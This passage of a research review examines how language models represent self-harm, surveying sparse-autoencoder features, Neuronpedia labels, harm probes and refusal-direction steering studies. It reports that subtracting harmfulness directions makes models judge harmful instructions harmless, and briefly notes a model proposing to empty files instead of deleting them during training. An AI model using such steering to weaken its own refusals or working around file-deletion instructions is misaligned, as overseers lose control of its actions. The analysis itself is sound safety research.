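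Each feature then gets two scores. If there are n pairs, and the feature is active on C of the original texts and D of the rewritten ones, then

precision = C / (C + D)

recall = C / n

Weng and colleagues kept features with precision above 0.75 and recall above 0.2. They set the recall threshold low because a feature often covers only a narrow part of a subject. For example, with 100 pairs about self-harm, they would keep a feature active on 30 originals and 5 rewrites, which has a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.3. They would drop a feature active on 90 originals and 60 rewrites because its precision is only 0.6, even though its recall is 0.9.

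These thresholds reliably rule out chance results only when there are many pairs. Suppose a feature is active on a random 10% of texts, regardless of subject. With ten pairs, it has about a 3% chance of passing both thresholds, so 1,000 such features would yield about 30 false discoveries. With 100 pairs, the chance falls to roughly one in 10,000. Weng and colleagues had 10,000 pairs across their four subjects.

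Partner texts are harder to write for self-harm because removing it from a disclosure tends to remove the distress as well, and then any feature for sadness will pass as a self-harm feature. A better partner for "I've started hurting myself again and I haven't told anyone" would be "I've started failing my classes again and I haven't told anyone", which keeps the first person, the relapse and the secrecy.

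*Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) uses a quicker method to find features for toxic language. It feeds a string of profane and derogatory terms through the SAE, takes the five features that are most strongly active and the ten that are active on the most tokens, and discards the irrelevant ones by reading their labels. This leaves three to eight features per layer. The method uses no contrasting texts, so it relies on the labels to remove features for grammar or punctuation. It also favours features for individual words, so a list of words about suicide would probably find features for mentions of suicide and could easily miss one that responds to a disclosure in plain language.

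### Testing a label

Researchers interpret a surviving feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. These texts can be misleading, because a feature that is most active on texts about suicide may also respond, at its ordinary activation levels, to illness or bad news. Weng and colleagues therefore sampled texts from each level of activation and had a language model write the label from them.

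Weng and colleagues then tested how well each label predicted activations. A language model received the label and a text and predicted where in the text the feature would be active. The label's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. Labels written by DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.33, those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.29 and those by QwQ-32B 0.19. Weng and colleagues treat 0.2 as the minimum for a label that makes sense to people. The share of labels scoring above that ranged from 80% for DeepSeek-R1 to 43% for QwQ-32B, so whether a feature counts as interpretable depends partly on which model wrote its label. Even the best average is low, since a correlation of 0.33 corresponds to only about a tenth of the variance in activation.

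A stricter test uses texts that resemble the target content but aren't examples of it. Weng and colleagues found three features that were active on the web addresses of pornographic sites, then tested them on invented addresses in the same style and on ordinary addresses. One feature was mostly inactive on both, while the other two responded to surface patterns such as strings of digits. For self-harm, an equivalent test sentence would be "this deadline is killing me", which uses alarming words but doesn't indicate risk.

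A feature found with English text also needs testing in other languages. In one case study by Weng and colleagues, features for sexual exploitation were active on an English prompt about child abuse, and the model refused. On a Hindi prompt, the features were weak or inactive and the model didn't respond safely. If a self-harm feature had the same weakness, a monitor based on it would miss users who write in less common languages.

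Even a feature that passes these tests may have gaps. In *A Is for Absorption*, Chanin et al. (2024) measured the precision and recall of SAE features at identifying the first letter of a word, a task where every correct answer is known. Some features that appeared to track a single letter failed to activate on some words starting with that letter. They call this problem absorption and attribute it to the pressure for sparsity. Changing the SAE's size or sparsity didn't solve it.

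This happens because of the sparsity penalty in the SAE loss function. Suppose that one direction represents suicide and an orthogonal direction represents crisis hotlines, and that a text contains both at strength 1. Two separate features reconstruct the activation with a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single combined feature reconstructs it equally well with a penalty of only 1.41λ, because the combined direction has length √2. Training therefore favours the combined feature. As a result, the general suicide feature does not activate on texts about hotlines, and someone who reads only the examples that activate it most strongly will not notice this gap.

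Because of such gaps, a single feature may be a poor detector even when its label is right. A classifier can use all the feature activations at once, but it isn't clear that this beats an ordinary probe. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni et al. (2025) found that simple baselines did as well as SAEs on several tasks, including finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data. But in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues report that SAE features outperformed both the model's raw activations and word counts on safety-related classification. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for self-harm. Until someone does, the better reason to use an SAE is that it may show what a probe is responding to.

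### The public features

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, has pages for many that concern suicide. A page gives one or more automatic labels, the share of tokens on which the feature is active, and the tokens that the feature promotes most. The promoted tokens come from a direct calculation. Every token t in the model's vocabulary has an output vector u, and adding a feature's direction d to the final activation changes that token's score by approximately

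u · d

The tokens with the largest values are the ones the feature makes more likely as the next word. Listing them is a useful way to check a feature's label, but mostly in late layers. In early layers, the list is often meaningless because the rest of the network still has to process the direction.

| Neuronpedia page | Automatic label | Tokens promoted most | Share of tokens active |
|---|---|---|---|
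| GPT-2 small, layer 8 | "mentions of suicide and related acts" | "bomber", "suicide", "pact", "prevention" | 0.041% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | "references to suicide and self-harm" | "suicide", "suicidal" | 0.107% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 7 | "suicide and death" (one of two labels) | Unrelated fragments | 0.091% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 6 (MLP) | "references to self-harm or suicidal ideation" | Unrelated code fragments | 0.084% |
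| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | "suicidal thoughts" (one of three labels) | "thoughts", in five languages | 0.221% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 25 | "topics related to suicide and mental health crises" | "your", "you" | 0.151% |
| Gemma-3-12B chat, layer 12 | "suicidal thoughts or behavior" | Unrelated fragments | 0.010% |
| Gemma-3-27B chat, layer 16 | "crisis hotline phone numbers" | Unrelated fragments | 0.164% |
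| Gemma-3-27B chat, layer 40 | "988 suicide hotline context" | "th", "%", "MHz" | 0.142% |
| Gemma-3-27B chat, layer 40 (transcoder) | "Lifeline: Suicide & Crisis" | Unrelated fragments | 0.005% |

(A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that predicts what a part of the network will output from what goes into it.)

The interpretation of the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct feature can depend heavily on the labeller. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled it "suicide and death". GPT-5, using a different method, tied it to talk of self-harm or suicide, especially when people state their own intent or discuss methods and attempts. Under Gemini's label, the feature would be active on mentions such as news reports and obituaries. GPT-5's label mainly covers disclosures, plus some discussion that could be either a mention or a request. A monitor for users at risk could use the feature if GPT-5's label is right, but would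 flag people who were only reading the news if Gemini's is. Testing the feature on a school's notice about an awareness assembly and on a first-person disclosure would largely settle which label is right. The tokens it promotes can't help, because the feature is in an early layer.

Labels can differ even when the same model produces them with the same method. GPT-4o mini labelled the layer-20 feature in Gemma-2-2B twice, once as being about suicidal ideation and "chronic mental health conditions", and once as being about the relationship between chronic pain and mental health. The feature promotes "thoughts" in English, Spanish, French, Italian and German, which fits another model's shorter label, "suicidal thoughts". But it is active on about one in 450 tokens of general text, which seems far too often for suicidal thoughts alone.

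The same arithmetic casts doubt on the 988 label (988 is the number of the US suicide and crisis line). Neuronpedia lists a sample of 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each for this feature, about 122 million tokens in total. If the 0.142% refers to this sample, the feature is active on some 173,000 tokens, or nearly three for every four prompts. The hotline can't plausibly come up that often in a general collection of chats. The tokens the feature promotes, "th", "%" and "MHz", follow numbers. A simpler explanation is that the feature responds to certain numbers and the labeller happened to see examples containing 988.

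Labels and promoted tokens agree best for the features in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, and both features seem to be tied to the word "suicide". The GPT-2 feature promotes "bomber", "pact" and "prevention", which all commonly follow that word, although "suicide bomber" relates to terrorism rather than self-harm. This feature would probably miss a disclosure that never uses the word. Another mention-type feature, in the chat model Gemma-2B-IT, has the Neuronpedia label "descriptions of incidents related to suicide and its aftermath".

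The layer-25 feature in Gemma-2-2B is in the model's last layer, where the tokens a feature promotes are most informative. This feature promotes "you" and "your", which suggests text that addresses a reader, perhaps advice on where to get help, more than a person writing about themselves. Its label, "crisis hotline phone numbers", also describes what a helper would provide. In conversation, such a feature could be active on the chatbot's reply but not on the user's message that prompted it. Researchers who want to detect risk should therefore record activity on the user's words separately from activity on the model's.

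None of these labels clearly describes a request for help with self-harm. Models may still have such a feature, because searching labels for "suicide" or "self-harm" finds only features whose labels contain those words.

### What a count of features means

*pSAE-chiatry*, a NeurIPS 2024 workshop paper, used SAEs and psychiatric expertise to look for features related to suicide, mania and psychosis across 25 layers of Gemma-2-2B. It found 29 features for suicide and 42 for sadness, but none for mania or paranoia. One suicide feature was more active on prompts about suicide than on those about homicide, and steering with a suicide feature changed the model's output.

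The homicide comparison bears most directly on whether the model represents self-harm separately from general harm. Homicide prompts also involve death and violence, so a feature for either of those would have been active on both sets. The result is therefore evidence against the model representing suicide only as general harm. It is consistent with either a fully separate representation or a specific component alongside a shared one. However, the comparison covers only one feature and two subjects, and a feature for the word "suicide" would give the same result if the word was more common in the suicide prompts. The evidence would be stronger with prompts that never name the act, and with a homicide feature that shows the reverse pattern.

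The number 29 is harder to interpret. It averages slightly more than one feature per layer, and because information persists in the residual stream, SAEs in neighbouring layers can detect the same thing. The 29 features could represent many aspects of suicide, or one or two aspects repeated across layers. Comparing the features' directions and checking whether they are active on the same tokens would help distinguish these possibilities.

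Counts also depend heavily on the dictionary. Weng and colleagues trained five SAEs on the MLP output at layer 17 of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. All of them had 20,480 features, and each allowed a different number of features to be active on a token. The number of features related to their four safety subjects varied enormously:

| Active features per token | Safety features found | Reconstruction error |
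|---|---|---|
| 20 | 366 | 0.0346 |
| 200 | 1,160 | 0.0191 |
| 500 | 775 | 0.0125 |
| 1,000 | 264 | 0.0061 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.0004 |

The model and layer were the same throughout, so the change from 1,160 safety features to zero does not reflect a difference in what the model represents. The most faithful SAE had no safety features. Weng and colleagues attribute the peak to the rarity of safety subjects. With 20 active features per token, the dictionary has to concentrate on a few main directions. With 1,000 or more, features spread out over common subjects, and few remain specific to rare ones. At 2,000, about a tenth of the dictionary is active on every token, so it is hard for any feature to be active on risky texts and inactive on their partners.

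The number of safety features also depends on where in the model the SAE is trained. With 200 active features per token, an SAE on the residual stream yielded 505 safety features, less than half as many as one on the MLP output of the same layer. Weng and colleagues published 1,758 labelled features across several layers, but self-harm isn't one of their four subjects. They trained the SAEs on data about the same four subjects, so even a thorough search of the SAEs might find little on suicide.

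A census of self-harm features should therefore report results for several dictionaries. Labelling every feature in each would take a lot of work, but Weng and colleagues found a measure that takes less. For each feature, they calculated the share of pairs in which it was active on the original text but not on the rewrite, then counted the features whose share exceeded 25%. As the number of active features rose from 20 to 2,000, this count rose from 130 to 406, then fell to 215, 25 and 3, closely tracking the number of labelled features. A researcher could calculate it for self-harm using only a good set of pairs.

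The same caution applies to the missing mania and paranoia features. *pSAE-chiatry* suggests that their absence points to critical gaps in the model's ability to handle complex psychiatric symptoms. It could just as well mean that the dictionary is too small, or that a broad feature covers several conditions. Neuronpedia lists such a feature in Gemma-2B-IT, labeled "medical concepts and disorders, specifically related to psychiatric conditions". Symptoms of mania, such as sleeplessness and grand plans, may also be divided among features that nobody would label "mania". Training a probe on texts about mania would be a quick test. If the probe could distinguish new texts about mania from well-matched controls, the information would be in the activations and the gap would be in the dictionary.

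No later study appears to have repeated the census. Repeating it is much easier now than in 2024, because larger dictionaries are available for newer chat models and researchers have more systematic ways to choose and test features.

### Risk factors inside suicide classifiers

Ghanadian and colleagues asked whether training a suicidal ideation classifier on a wider range of topics would make it represent risk factors more distinctly. They trained two versions of ALBERT, a small transformer. The baseline was trained on a University of Maryland dataset of Reddit posts, and the other version on 30% of those posts plus synthetic ChatGPT posts that covered more topics. They then trained SAEs with 4,096 features on the last layer's activations, which have 768 numbers.

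The cosine distances between each topic and unrelated Reddit posts included these:

| Topic | Baseline | With synthetic posts |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship problems | 0.178 | 0.513 |
| Financial crisis | 0.213 | 0.524 |
| Anxiety | 0.049 | 0.268 |
| Bullying | 0.019 | 0.206 |
| Hopelessness | 0.217 | 0.200 |
| Unemployment | 0.903 | 0.824 |

The distance rose for 11 of the 13 topics that Ghanadian and colleagues list and fell for hopelessness and unemployment. They conclude that the synthetic posts made the representations clearer and better structured.

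Writing style could also explain this result, because the test posts about risk factors were synthetic, while the unrelated posts came from real Reddit users. Only one of the two classifiers had seen synthetic posts in training, so it may have learned to recognise ChatGPT's style, which alone could increase the distance for most topics. Comparing synthetic posts about risk factors with synthetic posts about harmless subjects would remove this difference in style.

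Ghanadian and colleagues also attribute the hopelessness result to overlap with depression and anxiety, which doesn't explain it well. The distances compare each topic with unrelated posts, and two risk factors can resemble each other while both lie far from those posts. Anxiety, for example, moved much further from them. The drop of 0.017 for hopelessness may be noise, and repeated training runs would show whether it is.

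It is also somewhat unclear what the distances measure. In the method section, Ghanadian and colleagues describe taking each feature's highest activation in a post and then averaging across posts. In the results section, they instead average the activations of all the tokens in a post. If a feature has an activation of 5 on one token and 0 on the other 99, the post scores 5 by the highest value and 0.05 by the average. Taking the highest value also gives longer posts more chances to activate each feature, so a difference in length between the two groups could affect the distance.

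They also assigned every feature to the topic on which its average activation was highest, so a feature that averages 0.11 on anger and 0.10 on every other topic counts as an anger feature. The number of features assigned to a topic may therefore be a poor measure of how well the classifier represents it. Requiring a minimum margin between the top two topics would help.

The study has no causal test. Ghanadian and colleagues leave it to future research to amplify or fix features and see whether the classifier's predictions change. The study also uses everyday posts as the comparison, so it can't show whether the classifiers distinguish suicide from other harms.

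### Frontier models

All the self-harm features above come from open models with at most 27 billion parameters. Developers' system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) and interpretability papers from 2025 and 2026 do not appear to report any suicide or self-harm features in frontier models. Developers may have found such features without publishing them.

Anthropic uses sparse autoencoders on its largest models. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* has a section on white-box interpretability, meaning research on a model's internal activations. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic flagged training transcripts in which certain features were unusually active. One feature, labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", was active when the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them.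 That feature concerns the model's own conduct, but the same procedure could flag conversations in which a self-harm feature is unusually active.

Finding a self-harm feature wouldn't show that it influences the model's replies. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network are the useful predictor of whether it will steer the model's behavior. The text examples that activate the feature most strongly don't reveal those connections.

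## Testing whether self-harm is separate from general harmfulness

Probes can detect self-harm in a model's activations, and some SAE features are active mainly on text about suicide. Both could be true even if the model represents self-harm as just one topic within a general category of harm, so testing whether it is separate requires comparing it with other harms. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 have made part of this comparison. They subtract activations on one set of texts from activations on another, and the results depend heavily on the choice of texts.

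### How the control texts can decide the answer

Suppose that a model's average activation for requests of harm type i differs from its average for harmless text by

vᵢ = g + cᵢ

where g is the part that all types of harm share and cᵢ is the part specific to type i. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the c's have equal length and be at right angles to each other and to g. The cosine similarity between any two types is then

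cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) = ‖g‖² / (‖g‖² + ‖c‖²)

If g has length 3 and each c has length 1, the cosine is 0.9. A value this high makes it look as if the model hardly distinguishes self-harm from burglary.

Now compare each type with the average of all the harm types instead of with harmless text. For n types, the average is g + c̄, where c̄ is the mean of the c's. Subtracting it cancels g and leaves cᵢ − c̄. Two of these remainders have a dot product of −‖c‖²/n, and each has a squared length of ‖c‖²(1 − 1/n), so their cosine is

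−1 / (n − 1)

For 11 types, this is −0.1. Self-harm and burglary now seem unrelated, although the activations are the same as before.

The second formula contains neither g nor c, so the cosine would be −0.1 even if g were a thousand times as long as c. It would also average about −0.1 if the c's were only sampling noise. A low cosine after subtracting the average harm direction is therefore not evidence that a model separates types of harm.

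The first cosine is also hard to interpret. The shared part g contains everything that distinguishes the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, including differences in phrasing. The specific part c also contains the topic, so we can write c = t + h, where t is the topic and h is any harm signal specific to that type of harm. A helpline volunteer's question about self-harm contains t but neither g nor h. Only finding h would show that the model represents the harm in self-harm separately.

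In *The Pain Axis*, the choice of controls may have shaped the result. To find a direction for pain, the researchers subtracted the average activation of five control sets, one of them about fear. The resulting direction makes words like "hurt" more likely and words like "fear" and "concern" less likely, which they give as part of the reason pain and fear remain separable. But subtracting texts about fear would tend to push the direction away from fear words however the model represented pain and fear.

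### Fifty-five kinds of harm

*Death by a Thousand Directions* initially looks like strong evidence for folding. It trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 types of harm in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using each layer's attention output, then measured how many dimensions the 55 weight vectors occupy. The measurement relied on singular value decomposition, which finds the direction that accounts for as much of the vectors' total squared length (their "energy") as possible, then the next best direction at right angles to it, and so on. One dimension held 95% of the energy in every layer except the second-to-last.

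Self-harm is one of the 55 types, which come from the CatQA dataset. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) divides CatQA's 550 harmful questions into 11 categories with five types each. Self-harm falls under "physical harm", together with assault, hazardous materials, unsafe practices and weapon making. *Death by a Thousand Directions* reports no significant variance between types, though it doesn't discuss the self-harm probe specifically. Every probe had an accuracy above 0.84 and, outside layer 2, an AUC of at least 0.94.

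These scores may have little to do with people at risk of self-harm. The sample self-harm question in Bhardwaj and colleagues' paper is about how to get content promoting self-harm past moderators. The person asking wants to endanger others, and is neither disclosing their own risk nor requesting help to harm themselves.

The 95% figure also leaves more room for separate components than it seems to. In the simple model, the first dimension's share of the energy is

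(n‖g‖² + ‖c‖²) / (n‖g‖² + n‖c‖²)

With n = 55, this reaches 95% once g is about 4.3 times as long as c. Each type of harm could then have its own component almost a quarter as long as the shared one. That component is only 5% of the squared length, but its effect on later layers might still determine whether the model refuses or replies supportively. If the study had first subtracted the average of the 55 vectors, the remaining squared length in this ideal case would be spread evenly over 54 dimensions, and reaching 95% would take 52 of them.

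The shared component may also contain much besides harm. Each of the 55 probes learned to distinguish ten CatQA questions from the same ten harmless Alpaca prompts, so every probe is affected by any chance peculiarity of those prompts and by any general difference in form between the two sets. All 55 sample questions that Bhardwaj and colleagues print begin with "How can I", whereas Alpaca consists largely of instructions, so a probe could separate the two sets well by detecting how a question opens.

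The words that triggered the probes support this suspicion. On ordinary web text, the weapons probe at layer 16 and the data-theft probe at layer 19 shared nine of their ten highest-scoring words, including "the", "spokesman", "Halifax" and "Fairfield". The study also combined all 55 probes into one detector and tested it on harmful requests and school maths problems, which should be easy to tell apart. Accuracy averaged 0.65, compared with 0.90 on the probes' own test data.

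Even the 0.90 is unreliable because the samples are so small. The study held out 10% of the data for testing, which would be two of 20 prompts if the data was split by prompt. The probes were trained on every token, so the split may have been by token instead. Tokens from the same prompt could then appear in both the training and test data, and a probe could score well by recognising prompts from its training data.

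With so little data, the specific parts of the weight vectors are probably mostly noise. The researchers grouped the vectors with a clustering algorithm and compared the groups with CatQA's 11 categories, using a score where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The average score was 0.0003, and no layer exceeded 0.072. The self-harm probe was therefore no more likely to be grouped with the assault probe than with the tax planning probe. Either the model organises harm very differently from CatQA, or ten prompts aren't enough to estimate c.

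The study next removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes did almost as well, with a mean AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.97. The researchers suggest that each type of harm may have a nonlinear representation. A simpler explanation is that the first probe captured only part of a linear signal. If its weights lie at an angle θ to the difference between the two group averages, removing that direction leaves sin θ of the difference, which is 71% at 45°. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* removed the difference in means itself, and little linear signal remained.

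The new probes had less in common with one another. In every layer, one dimension held at least 84% but less than 95% of their energy, which in the ideal case makes g between 2.3 and 4.3 times as long as c. The experiments on the model's replies are also inconclusive. Removing all 55 original directions raised the number of safe replies from 89 to 91 out of 100, and so did removing only the dominant one. Folding predicts equal effects, but a change of two replies is too small to support any conclusion.

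### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

A model may seem to treat two harms alike only because it refuses both. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* offers a way to avoid this problem. Chat models wrap each user message in a fixed template, which adds a few tokens after the user's last word. The study compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the template in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

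The model's mistakes, in which it answers a harmful instruction or refuses a harmless one, help distinguish harmfulness from refusal. At the user's last token, activations in these cases mostly grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, but at the last template token they grouped by whether the model refused. The researchers therefore computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

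Adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless instructions. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in 94% of cases at its best layer, and the refusal direction did so in 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

The researchers designed a reply-inversion task to separate the two effects. The model reads an instruction, followed by a question such as whether the prompt could cause harm, and must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The right answer for a harmless instruction is therefore "No", which is also a way to refuse. For harmless instructions, adding the harmfulness direction pushed the answer towards "Certainly", as if the model now judged the instruction harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction pushed the answer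 towards "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to all the input tokens, including the template, because it had almost no effect otherwise. Some of the difference in results could come from where they intervened. Still, the case for separate harmfulness and refusal signals is fairly strong, because the way activations group without any intervention also supports it.

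Self-harm and burglary requests may produce similar activations at the end of the chat template because the model is about to refuse both. Activations at the last token of the user's message are more likely to show whether the model distinguishes the two kinds of harm.

### Differences between categories

The same study computed harmfulness and refusal directions for each of CatQA's 11 categories:

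- illegal activity
- child abuse
- hate, harassment and violence
- malware
- physical harm
- economic harm
- fraud and deception
- adult content
- political campaigning
- privacy violation
- tailored financial advice

Self-harm has no direction of its own in this analysis. It makes up one of the five types within physical harm.

For each category, the researchers averaged the cosine similarity between its direction and those of the other ten. Harmfulness directions varied more between categories than refusal directions. They highlight the hate, harassment and violence category in Qwen2, which had an average cosine of 0.6 for harmfulness and 0.89 for refusal. If every pair had a cosine of about 0.6, g would be only about 1.2 times as long as c in the simple model, far below the 4.3 that corresponds to the 95% figure in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. The two studies used different models,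 parts of the network and methods of finding directions. *Death by a Thousand Directions* also repeated its analysis on Qwen2 and needed a lower energy threshold to get down to one dimension, so the choice of model explains part of the gap.

The researchers then tested whether the differences matter, using the reply-inversion task with harmful instructions from the hate category. They subtracted various harmfulness directions and counted how often Qwen2 answered "No", taking the best layer for each:

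| Direction subtracted | Share of "No" answers |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
| Average of all categories | 52% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |

The average direction's weaker effect suggests that the model represents self-harm partly separately from other kinds of harm. If it represented them all the same way, the average should have worked at least as well as any single direction, because averaging reduces noise.

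But averaging also shortens the direction, since the category-specific parts partly cancel. With a typical cosine of 0.6 and 11 categories, the average would be about 80% as long as a single category's direction. The study added directions at their natural length, so the average probably steered the model less strongly. Scaling all the directions to the same length would show how much of the drop from 100% to 52% comes from the shorter length.

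The result for adult content suggests that harms may fall into groups that share a component. For example, hate and adult content could share one that political campaigning lacks. The simple model excludes this by setting all the c's at right angles. If harms do form groups, self-harm might be close to violence and child abuse but far from fraud. Its average cosine with all other harms would hide this, so a study of self-harm should report each cosine separately.

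### Whether a general harm detector recognises self-harm

A more direct test is to train a detector on other harms and see whether it recognises self-harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* comes close to this in an appendix. Its "Latent Guard" averages the activations of 100 harmful instructions and of 100 harmless ones, then classifies a new text by which average it resembles more. The researchers tested it on a moderation dataset from OpenAI with eight categories, including self-harm:

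| Model | Self-harm texts flagged | Texts flagged in the other seven categories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 94.1% | 79.8% to 86.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 50.9% | 20.0% to 39.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.9% | 25.0% to 41.9% |

In all three models, the detector flagged a larger share of texts about self-harm than of any other category. If the models represented self-harm separately from other harms, the detector should have flagged self-harm texts least. This is the best available evidence that the models' representation of self-harm contains the shared part g.

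The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 51 self-harm texts, so each text would account for about two percentage points. It is also unclear from the study whether the 100 harmful instructions excluded self-harm, and including even a few about self-harm could help the detector.

The large gap between Llama 2 and the other models may reflect only the threshold, though the researchers attribute it to Llama 2's more uniform representation of harm. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations, the Llama 2 detector also flagged 65% of the safe texts, compared with 20% for Qwen2 and 17% for Llama 3. Combining these false-positive rates with the self-harm results under the normal approximation gives AUCs of about 0.80 for Llama 2, 0.73 for Qwen2 and 0.77 for Llama 3. These estimates are rough because the safe texts come from a different dataset,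 but they suggest that the three detectors separate self-harm texts from safe ones about equally well, better than chance but far from perfectly.

When the researchers added some harmful examples from the moderation dataset, the share of self-harm texts flagged rose to 92% in Qwen2 and Llama 3. This doesn't necessarily show that the general detector lacked something specific to self-harm, because the only set of added examples they describe consists of 50 sexual texts. If they used only those, the detector needed to learn the style of the dataset, not anything about self-harm. The rise could also come with more false positives, which they don't report for this dataset.

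Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, ran another partial transfer test, this time on disclosures. They computed a direction from harmful and harmless instructions, excluding any about suicide or self-harm, and used it to predict which disclosures a model would refuse. Across three datasets, the AUC was 0.73 to 0.90 in Phi-4-mini and 0.88 to 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B.

A direction learned from other harms therefore carries over to self-harm in that it predicts which disclosures models refuse. Goel and colleagues took activations from the end of the prompt, where refusal signals are strongest, and scored only disclosures. The AUC measures how well the direction separates refused disclosures from answered ones, but not whether it separates disclosures from ordinary posts. They note that the result doesn't establish that models interpret disclosures as harmful requests. Two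 of their datasets also contain control posts, so scoring those along the same direction would show how well it separates them from disclosures.

### Removing the shared part

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, came closest to isolating the signal specific to one type of harm. For each of CatQA's 11 categories, they built 100 pairs of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, with similar topics and wording. The difference between the model's average activations on the harmful and harmless prompts, taken at the user's last token, gave a direction for each category. Another set of pairs, drawn from all the categories, gave a general harm direction. They then removed the component along this general direction from each category's direction.

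In the simple model, projecting out the general direction is the same as subtracting the average. The general direction is g + c̄, each category's projection onto it is exactly g + c̄, and the remainder is cᵢ − c̄. The remainders would have cosines of −0.1 with each other regardless of what the language model represented. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by adding each remainder to the activations of harmless instructions and using the reply-inversion task to test whether the model then classified the instructions as harmful.

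In Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the remainders for hate and adult content had the largest effects. Those for physical harm, child abuse, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller positive effects, and the other five had little or none. The 11 categories ranked similarly in all three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97, so the differences between categories are unlikely to be noise.

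The physical harm category therefore keeps some harm signal after the shared part is removed. But only a fifth of its prompts concern self-harm, so the rest could have produced the whole effect. Repeating the experiment with 100 pairs about self-harm would be straightforward.

The pairs would need to be more closely matched than the ones Park and colleagues used. In their self-harm example, the harmful prompt asks for a caption that romanticises self-harm, and the harmless one asks for a caption about healthy ways to cope with stress. Only the first mentions self-harm, so the difference between them contains the topic t as well as h. Adding this difference to a recipe request might make the model classify the request as harmful just because it now seems to be about self-harm. A better harmless prompt would ask for a caption encouraging people who self-harm to talk to someone they trust. Topic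 is unlikely to explain all the results, though, since the remainders for malware and fraud had little effect despite their unsavoury subjects.

Park and colleagues also kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. For self-harm, this filter would drop the requests that a model answers with support instead of a refusal. Those requests are the most likely to show that the model treats self-harm differently.

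Judging something harmful and refusing it were also separable in these experiments. In Qwen2.5, the remainder for hate raised the rate of harm judgments by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals in only 1.0% of cases. The remainder for illegal activity raised harm judgments by 5.1 points and caused refusals in 7.1% of cases.

A remainder is at right angles to the general harm direction in the layer where the researchers add it. Yet in most cases, adding it made activations in later layers more similar to the general harm direction, and this effect was larger than with random directions. The later layers seem to convert a specific harm signal into a general one. A model could therefore represent self-harm separately in one layer and as part of general harm in a later one. This would also make the two harder to tell apart by steering, because adding the specific part would eventually strengthen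 the shared part.

### A test that would settle the question

Four comparisons on the same model would be enough to choose between the three answers. Two check that a self-harm probe detects self-harm, and the other two measure how much the model's representation of self-harm overlaps with its representations of other harms.

Another test is whether a classifier can separate self-harm from other harms. X-Sensitive's other labels would allow this test on social media posts. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) ran a similar test on two types of prompts that Gemma-2-9B refuses, harmful requests and prompts about the model itself. A classifier separated them perfectly, with average scores of 81 for harmful requests, −78 for prompts about the model, and 3 for ordinary prompts. In the simple model, the direction between two types is c₁ − c₂, and harmless text scores zero along it whatever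 the length of g. Such a result therefore shows that the two types differ, but not how much they share. The test is useful for self-harm mainly because failing to separate it from other harms would be strong evidence that the model folds self-harm into general harmfulness.

Another test compares self-harm with distress that doesn't involve self-harm, such as grief or panic about exams. *The Pain Axis* is a good model for the controls because each of its control sets shares one property with pain but lacks pain. Sentences about injuries that the person can't feel scored well below painful ones but above all the other controls, so the direction was still responding somewhat to injury. A self-harm study could use texts that share the despair, the wounds or the vocabulary of a disclosure but make clear that nobody is at risk of self-harm.

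The third comparison tests whether a probe trained on every other type of harm transfers to self-harm. The training data pairs each type of harm with harmless texts on the same topic, and the test data contains self-harm requests and harmless texts about self-harm. Repeating this with each of the other harms left out in turn shows how well transfer usually works. An AUC of 0.75 on self-harm would mean that transfer is about as good as usual if the other harms also averaged 0.75, but much worse than usual if they averaged 0.95.

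For the fourth, the researcher estimates the shared direction, g, from the other harms alone, removes it, and trains a new probe to tell self-harm requests from harmless texts about self-harm. Including self-harm in the estimate would remove part of its specific component too. The researcher should also check the removal by training a new probe on some of the other harms and testing it on the rest. If that probe does better than chance, some of g remains, and success on self-harm would not show that self-harm is represented separately.

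If general harm detectors transfer to self-harm as well as they do to other harms, and the new self-harm probe fails, the model represents self-harm as part of general harm. If transfer fails and the new probe succeeds, the model represents self-harm separately. If both succeed, the representation has a shared component and a specific one. The existing evidence leans towards the last outcome, because general detectors transfer to self-harm to some extent and the physical-harm remainder still has an effect, but neither finding isolates self-harm well enough to be sure.

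Disclosures of self-harm need their own version of the test, with harmless first-person accounts as controls, because a model could represent requests about self-harm as general harm while still representing disclosures separately. Each version should cover every layer, given what Park and colleagues found about later layers, and should use the last token of the user's message.

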